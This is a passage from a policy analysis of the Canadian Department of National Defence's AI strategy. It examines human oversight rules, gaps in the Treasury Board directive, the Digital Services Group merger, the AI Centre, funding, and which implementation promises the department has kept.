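A spokesperson for National Defence, Kened Sadiku, told Reevely that human involvement lets people challenge biased data and hold a decision-maker accountable. But to challenge data, people need time to examine it and the skill to spot problems. Matthew da Mota of the Canadian Shield Institute, writing in the Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* (2026), warned that AI could degrade the military judgement it is meant to support, partly because people's skills would atrophy. An officer who has approved a machine's suggestions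 for years may no longer be good at spotting a bad one.

The rule also has little legal backing. In July 2026, the legal scholar Craig Martin described Canada's approach as "studied ambiguity" in *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*. Canada had voiced support for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it had not backed negotiations on binding international rules or enacted "any meaningful domestic constraints" on military AI. Martin urged Canada to support a draft text that more than 70 states had endorsed by March as a basis for negotiation. Without a binding treaty or a Canadian statute, the department could weaken its rule by issuing a new strategy.

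### Where Treasury Board rules stop

Federal departments take many of their rules on AI from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees how the government is run. The main set of rules is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Before a department puts an automated decision system into production, it must assess the system's likely impact, publish the results and apply the safeguards that match that impact.

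Much of what DND/CAF wants to do falls outside that directive. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits it to administrative decisions, broadly those that affect a person's rights, privileges or interests. The 2021 version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also excluded national security systems. A tool that helped decide which recruits to accept would probably have to comply. The navy's failure-prediction system would not, because it makes no administrative decision, and neither would software that suggests targets.

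The most detailed federal rules on AI therefore apply to some office uses and almost no combat uses. The laws of war and the forces' rules of engagement still cover combat, and the military conducts a legal review of each new weapon, but none of these requires the department to publish an impact assessment.

The Department of National Defence acknowledged that some of its uses may fall into this gap and expected the gap to widen as AI developed faster than the law. Where no rules existed, it planned to have L1s develop guidance together, so the branches that want a system could end up writing the rules for it. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that national security systems were outside its scope and would need additional provisions, according to openparliament.ca. NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*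 (2025) may provide some outside scrutiny, since it covers how departments define, use and govern AI.

### What the department assumed AI could do

The strategy's rules were designed around the AI of early 2024. The Department of National Defence's *What is AI?* states that "even the most advanced AI today is narrow AI", meaning tools for specific tasks such as recognizing patterns. The department left out general AI, which could do any cognitive task at least as well as a human, because experts disagreed about whether anyone would ever build it. It also listed eight weaknesses of AI.

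At least three of the eight claims no longer held by December 2026: that AI cannot learn across problems, that it learns poorly from limited data, and that it cannot use facts from outside its training data. The same general-purpose models now write software, prove theorems and look up information they were not trained on. They have also become much better at unfamiliar problems, with steep gains on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of puzzles in which a model has to work out a rule from a few examples. The claim about outside facts was doubtful even in 2024, since the department's chatbot worked by finding passages in policy documents.

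AI systems can also be biased, and in March 2026 Anthropic said even its most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", as Reevely reported.

A shortage of data should therefore rule out fewer projects under the department's test. A unit with a manual and a handful of examples may now have enough to start, although predicting engine failures still takes engine data. The comparison with existing methods becomes harder to pass, because those methods now include general-purpose models that anyone can buy. A chatbot built from scratch should have to outperform one of these models too. Human control also becomes harder to match to the risk when the same model can answer questions about dress rules and sort intelligence reports. The department would need to set controls for each use, not just approve the model once.

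Leaving out general AI is also harder to defend. Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security, another contributor to the Network for Strategic Analysis forum, argues that Canada should plan for general AI even if it will not build it, because a country that will not build such systems has all the more reason to shape the rules while it can. He cites the conclusion of a scenario exercise, co-hosted by the government's own Privy Council Office, that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. Devlen was criticizing Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026, but the defence strategy also leaves out general AI, and its 2030 deadline falls within roughly the same period.

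## Who has to deliver the strategy, and what has been delivered

The strategy's last page gives most of the planning to the Digital Transformation Office. The Department of National Defence promised that the office would produce a staged implementation plan with timelines, milestones and performance indicators, a governance model, and a framework setting out who is accountable for what. The promise of a governance model is firmer than the one under the first line of effort, where the department said only that it would consider options for governance. The AI Centre, which did not yet exist, would lead work on the ethics and risk framework and on the standards and checklists for project teams.

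The department also promised an implementation directive "laying out responsibilities and timelines". It did not say who would write the directive or how it would differ from the staged plan, which would also contain timelines. A directive normally carries orders, and only the deputy minister and the Chief of the Defence Staff, between them, can give orders to every L1. An earlier joint directive from the holders of those two posts, in July 2017, created the post of Chief Data Officer and set out to build an analytics capability, according to the Department of National Defence.

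### The merger of May 2024

The Digital Transformation Office was about 15 months old when the strategy came out. In December 2022 it took over the work of the Department of National Defence's data branch and added new duties, including support for machine learning and AI, according to the department's *Message from the Deputy Minister regarding the Digital Transformation Office* (2022).

On 1 May 2024, 55 days after the strategy's release, Matthews and Eyre merged the office with the Chief Information Officer Group to form the Digital Services Group. The new group inherited both mandates, including AI, according to the Department of National Defence's *DM/CDS Announcement of the Digital Services Group (DSG)* (2024). The duty to write the implementation plan should therefore have passed to the group, but Matthews and Eyre did not mention the AI strategy in the announcement.

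Ross Ermel, who had run the Digital Transformation Office, stayed in charge after the merger as Assistant Deputy Minister (Digital Services) and Defence Chief Digital Officer. In an interview for Global Government Forum's *Towards a digital operating model* (2025), he named the merger as both his organization's top achievement of 2024 and the source of its biggest challenge. He called reshaping the group "a vast undertaking" that involved thousands of employees. One of his main priorities for 2025 was a new operating model built around services. He welcomed the AI Centre as an opportunity but did not mention an implementation plan for AI. The interview had only five questions, so it is weak evidence of his priorities, but it shows that the group was still reorganizing ten months after the strategy appeared.

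The merger left unclear how much authority Ermel had over the commands. The Digital Services Group is an L1, so its head is at the same level as the heads of the commands whose AI projects the group is supposed to coordinate. The title of Defence Chief Digital Officer suggests wider powers, but Matthews and Eyre did not explain what the officer could require of other L1s. If the navy and the group disagreed about a project, the deputy minister or the Chief of the Defence Staff would probably have to settle it.

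Some of the digital work also lies outside the Digital Services Group. The Canadian Joint Forces Command has its own project to build data platforms, modernize old systems and strengthen governance, according to *Senior Business Transformation Architect to support Strengthening the Digital Backbone Project*, a notice on the federal procurement site CanadaBuys. Another notice on the site, *Senior Technology Architect in support of CAF Digital Transformation*, shows that a unit of the same command aligns the forces' development work on digital transformation. The notices closed on 1 May and 9 June 2026, so the command was still looking for senior specialists more than two years into the strategy. An AI tool for joint operations could depend on data platforms that the group does not control.

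### Who holds the posts

Matthews, who signed the promise, is no longer responsible for keeping it. Christiane Fox has been deputy minister since 29 January 2026, according to the Department of National Defence's *Deputy Minister of National Defence*. Ermel's official biography, the department's *Assistant Deputy Minister (Digital Services Group)* (2025), still listed him as head of the group on 8 August 2025. He served 34 years as an armoured officer and later developed a digital talent strategy for the federal government, which is useful experience for the AI strategy's work on talent and training.

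Major-General Christopher Zimmer, working under Ermel, became Defence Chief Data Officer in the merger and combined the role with that of Chief Digital Transformation. The data role has become more important to AI since January 2026, when the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) recommended that chief data officers have "a lead function in AI adoption" and in AI governance and policy, because they already work on data analytics and data science. The guide also advises staff to ask the chief data officer whether the department's data are mature enough before starting an AI project, and to consider simpler automation if they are not. It applies to departments covered by the federal policy on digital services and encourages others to follow it as good practice.

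At DND/CAF, the merger put the chief data officer in the same group that now houses the AI Centre. But the department's June 2026 account of the Centre does not mention the chief data officer, which leaves open whether the Centre reports to that person. The reporting line would matter whenever a promising project had poor data, because a chief data officer would have good reason to hold back a project that a centre with orders to speed up adoption would let continue.

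### The AI Centre and its models abroad

The department has most clearly kept its promise to create an AI Centre. The Department of National Defence set it up in the summer of 2024, a few months after the strategy's release, "to execute the Department's AI Strategy". The Centre works mainly on responsible use, experimentation, risk management and basic AI literacy. The department gives no budget, staff numbers or director's name in its account, so an outsider cannot tell whether the Centre is large enough for its duties under three of the five lines of effort.

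The strategy justified the Centre by pointing to those of three allies, dating the American Joint AI Center and the Australian Defence AI Centre to 2018 and the British one to April 2022. The Australian date is doubtful. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Supporting decision advantage with the Defence AI Centre* gives July 2024, and iTnews' *Defence's AI Centre hunts value in 1 billion unstructured documents* gives the end of 2024. The strategy may refer to an earlier body, but it cites no source. If either later date is right, the Australian centre did not yet exist when Canada cited it as a model, and Canada was not as far behind Australia as the strategy implied.

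The American example was also out of date because the Pentagon had merged its AI centre into a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022, putting data and AI under one head. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat now recommends a similar arrangement.

Britain's Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre is closer to the Canadian plan. It provides common services and expertise so that local units can adopt AI, and also develops and scales up its own projects.

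Australia is the most useful comparison because its centre is about the same age, at least by the commission's date. It uses a "hub and spoke" model, in which a central team coordinates and other parts of the defence organization build and deploy their own tools. In its first year, the centre helped deliver a playbook, an AI register, a set of standards, and training for users and for the senior leaders accountable for AI. A separate board governs data and AI. The centre had a dozen full-time employees in 2025, according to iTnews, so a small team can produce visible results.

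About two years after its creation, Canada's centre was "developing and sharing" playbooks, tools, case studies and governance frameworks. That wording does not distinguish finished work from drafts. Both governments are describing their own achievements, and a finished playbook may still be bad, but an outsider could at least ask to see each item on the Australian list.

### Money and staff

The best public figures on the Digital Services Group come from a ministerial briefing, the Department of National Defence's *Overview of Level 1 Organizational Mandates and Priorities*. It lists 4,265 employees and a budget of C$718 million for the group. The briefing is undated, but it includes budget figures for 2025–26 and describes spending 2 per cent of gross domestic product on defence as a goal that still needs a plan. In June 2025, the government committed to reaching that level by March 2026,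 so the briefing was probably written in the spring of 2025.

The group told the minister that it lacked the resources to maintain its existing systems, including the pay system and essential cyber security. It wanted about C$200 million more a year to support them and reduce "technical debt", the backlog of postponed updates. It wanted another C$100 million a year for digital foundations, such as cloud computing cleared for information up to Top Secret and a layer to connect separate sources of data. Together these requests came to 42 per cent of its budget.

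AI depends especially on the second request, but the briefing mentions AI only in describing the group's mandate. The group did not list AI among its top issues, and its examples of unfunded emerging capabilities were 5G and 6G networks, quantum technology and cyber. This could mean that the AI Centre already had enough money, or that the group put more basic needs first. A new minister reading this part of the briefing would not have learned that the group had an AI strategy to carry out by 2030.

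Simpson and colleagues estimate that the US military spends close to US$2 billion a year on AI. The Digital Services Group's whole budget is well under half that amount, and must also cover networks, software licences and cyber security.

The department has since received much more money. The 2025 federal budget included C$81.1 billion over several years for the military, according to the Department of National Defence's *2026-27 Departmental Plan* (2026). The department plans to spend C$51.7 billion in 2026–27, up from C$33.9 billion in 2024–25. Part of the increase comes from the Canadian Coast Guard, which joined the defence portfolio in 2025. Without the nearly C$4 billion planned for coast guard programs, the increase is still about 41 per cent. The C$300 million the group wanted is less than 0.6 per cent of the 2026–27 total, so the department could now afford it.

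Some of the money is reaching the underlying digital infrastructure. The department and Shared Services Canada, the federal information technology agency, are modernizing networks at more than 480 sites and extending secure cloud services. But the plan's summary groups digital systems with military bases and housing under one heading, with planned spending of C$7.3 billion, and does not show how much goes to the Digital Services Group or to AI. The department also plans to cut C$459.4 million in 2026–27, partly by automating work and merging duplicate information technology processes. Those cuts could create demand for AI but reduce the budgets of the teams that would support it.

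### Which promises the department has kept

The table shows who was responsible for each main product in March 2024 and what the department has reported since. "Not mentioned" means the department's June 2026 account of the AI Centre omits the item. The item may still exist, because the department directs staff to an internal site for the Centre's guidance and tools.

| Promise | Who owed it | Status |
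|---|---|---|
| AI Centre | DND/CAF, no office named | Done: set up in summer 2024 |
| Implementation directive | No office named | Not mentioned |
| Staged plan with timelines and milestones | Digital Transformation Office | Not mentioned |
| AI maturity assessment | No office named | Not mentioned |
| Performance indicators | Digital Transformation Office | Not mentioned |
| Governance model | Digital Transformation Office | Reported in progress |
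| Ethics principles and risk framework | AI Centre | Ethics framework reported in use; risk work in progress |
| Standards, checklists and tools | AI Centre | Reported in progress |

The four items marked "not mentioned" would let outsiders measure progress. The June 2026 account came 27 months after the strategy and describes the Centre as the body that carries it out, so it would have been a natural place to announce a baseline or a timetable. Most likely, these documents are internal or the department has not finished them. Either way, Parliament and the public would have no measure of progress. Unfinished documents would be the more serious problem, because a late maturity assessment cannot establish where the department stood in 2024.

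The department already publishes indicators for other work. Its *Departmental Plan 2025-26* (2025), for example, set a target of fulfilling 100 per cent of requests for help with air search and rescue by 31 March 2026. The department could also publish an indicator for AI, perhaps the share of active AI projects that have completed a risk assessment. The AI Project Inventory would supply the total number of projects, provided that commands register all of them.

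It is less clear whether governance has been delivered. The department's June 2026 account refers to "established governance" but also says the Centre is developing governance frameworks. Both could be true if a committee exists but has no rules yet. The department does not name a committee or explain who can approve, change or stop a project, which a governance model would have to settle.

There is better evidence for the ethics framework. According to the Department of National Defence's *2024-25 Departmental Results Report* (2025), the AI Centre and a Defence Operational AI Lab supported AI projects "guided by the Defence AI Ethics Framework" in 2024–25, so a framework of that name existed by the end of March 2025. The report's summary does not explain whether the framework contains the risk framework and operating practices that the strategy also promised, or whether it changed any project.

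The same report credits the AI Centre and IDEaS, the innovation program, with "operational prototypes" in cyber defence, autonomous systems and digital command and control. This is the closest the department comes to claiming that the strategy has produced working AI. But the Centre was only about nine months old when the reporting year ended, and IDEaS was much older, so some of the prototypes may have begun before the strategy. The summary does not give the number of prototypes or identify which ones used AI. A prototype also does not show that a unit can use the system every day, with trained people and money to maintain it.

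Some AI work would probably have gone ahead without the strategy. According to the department's plan for 2025–26, NORAD is testing AI in planning and operations through the Global Information Dominance Experiment, an American-led series. The work fits the strategy's priorities, but NORAD coordinates it with American offices. If it succeeds, the department could count it towards becoming AI-enabled even if the AI Centre contributed nothing.

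Credit for results is difficult to assign, as recruitment shows. Rebuilding the forces was one of the first purposes the strategy set for AI. In 2024–25 the regular force enrolled 6,706 people, 210 more than its target. The department attributes the progress to a new online application portal, streamlined processes and changes to security, medical and aptitude screening, and does not mention AI in that part of its report. These were ordinary administrative reforms, and any AI recruiting tool should now have to improve on them. Readiness continued to decline in the same year because of shortages of people and equipment.

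### Evidence from outside the department

Some outside criticism concerns the digital technology the strategy depends on. In *Empowering Defence in the Digital Age*, the retired vice-admiral Ron Lloyd (2025) wrote that the most significant challenge facing the forces was making good use of digital technology, including AI. He warned that Canada would not get the most from any new combat equipment without the right digital tools. His warning and the Digital Services Group's request for more money came at about the same time and support each other. The group had a budget to defend, but Lloyd had already left the forces. Neither Lloyd nor Salt shows whether the department has written its directive or finished its maturity assessment.

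The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency is better placed than a think tank to find out, because it can examine classified records. It opened a review of AI in national security in October 2025. If the review extends to DND/CAF, the agency could ask for the missing documents and check whether projects followed the ethics framework.

A public register of federal AI systems offers a more limited check. It opened in November 2025 with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, according to *Canada's AI & Data Leadership for a Trusted Digital Future* by Celio Oliveira (2026), the federal government's chief data officer. An entry from the department would show that it had disclosed a system, but not that the system worked or that the strategy had produced it. An auditor with security clearance could learn more by comparing the register with the AI Centre's inventory and asking why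 each missing project was left out.
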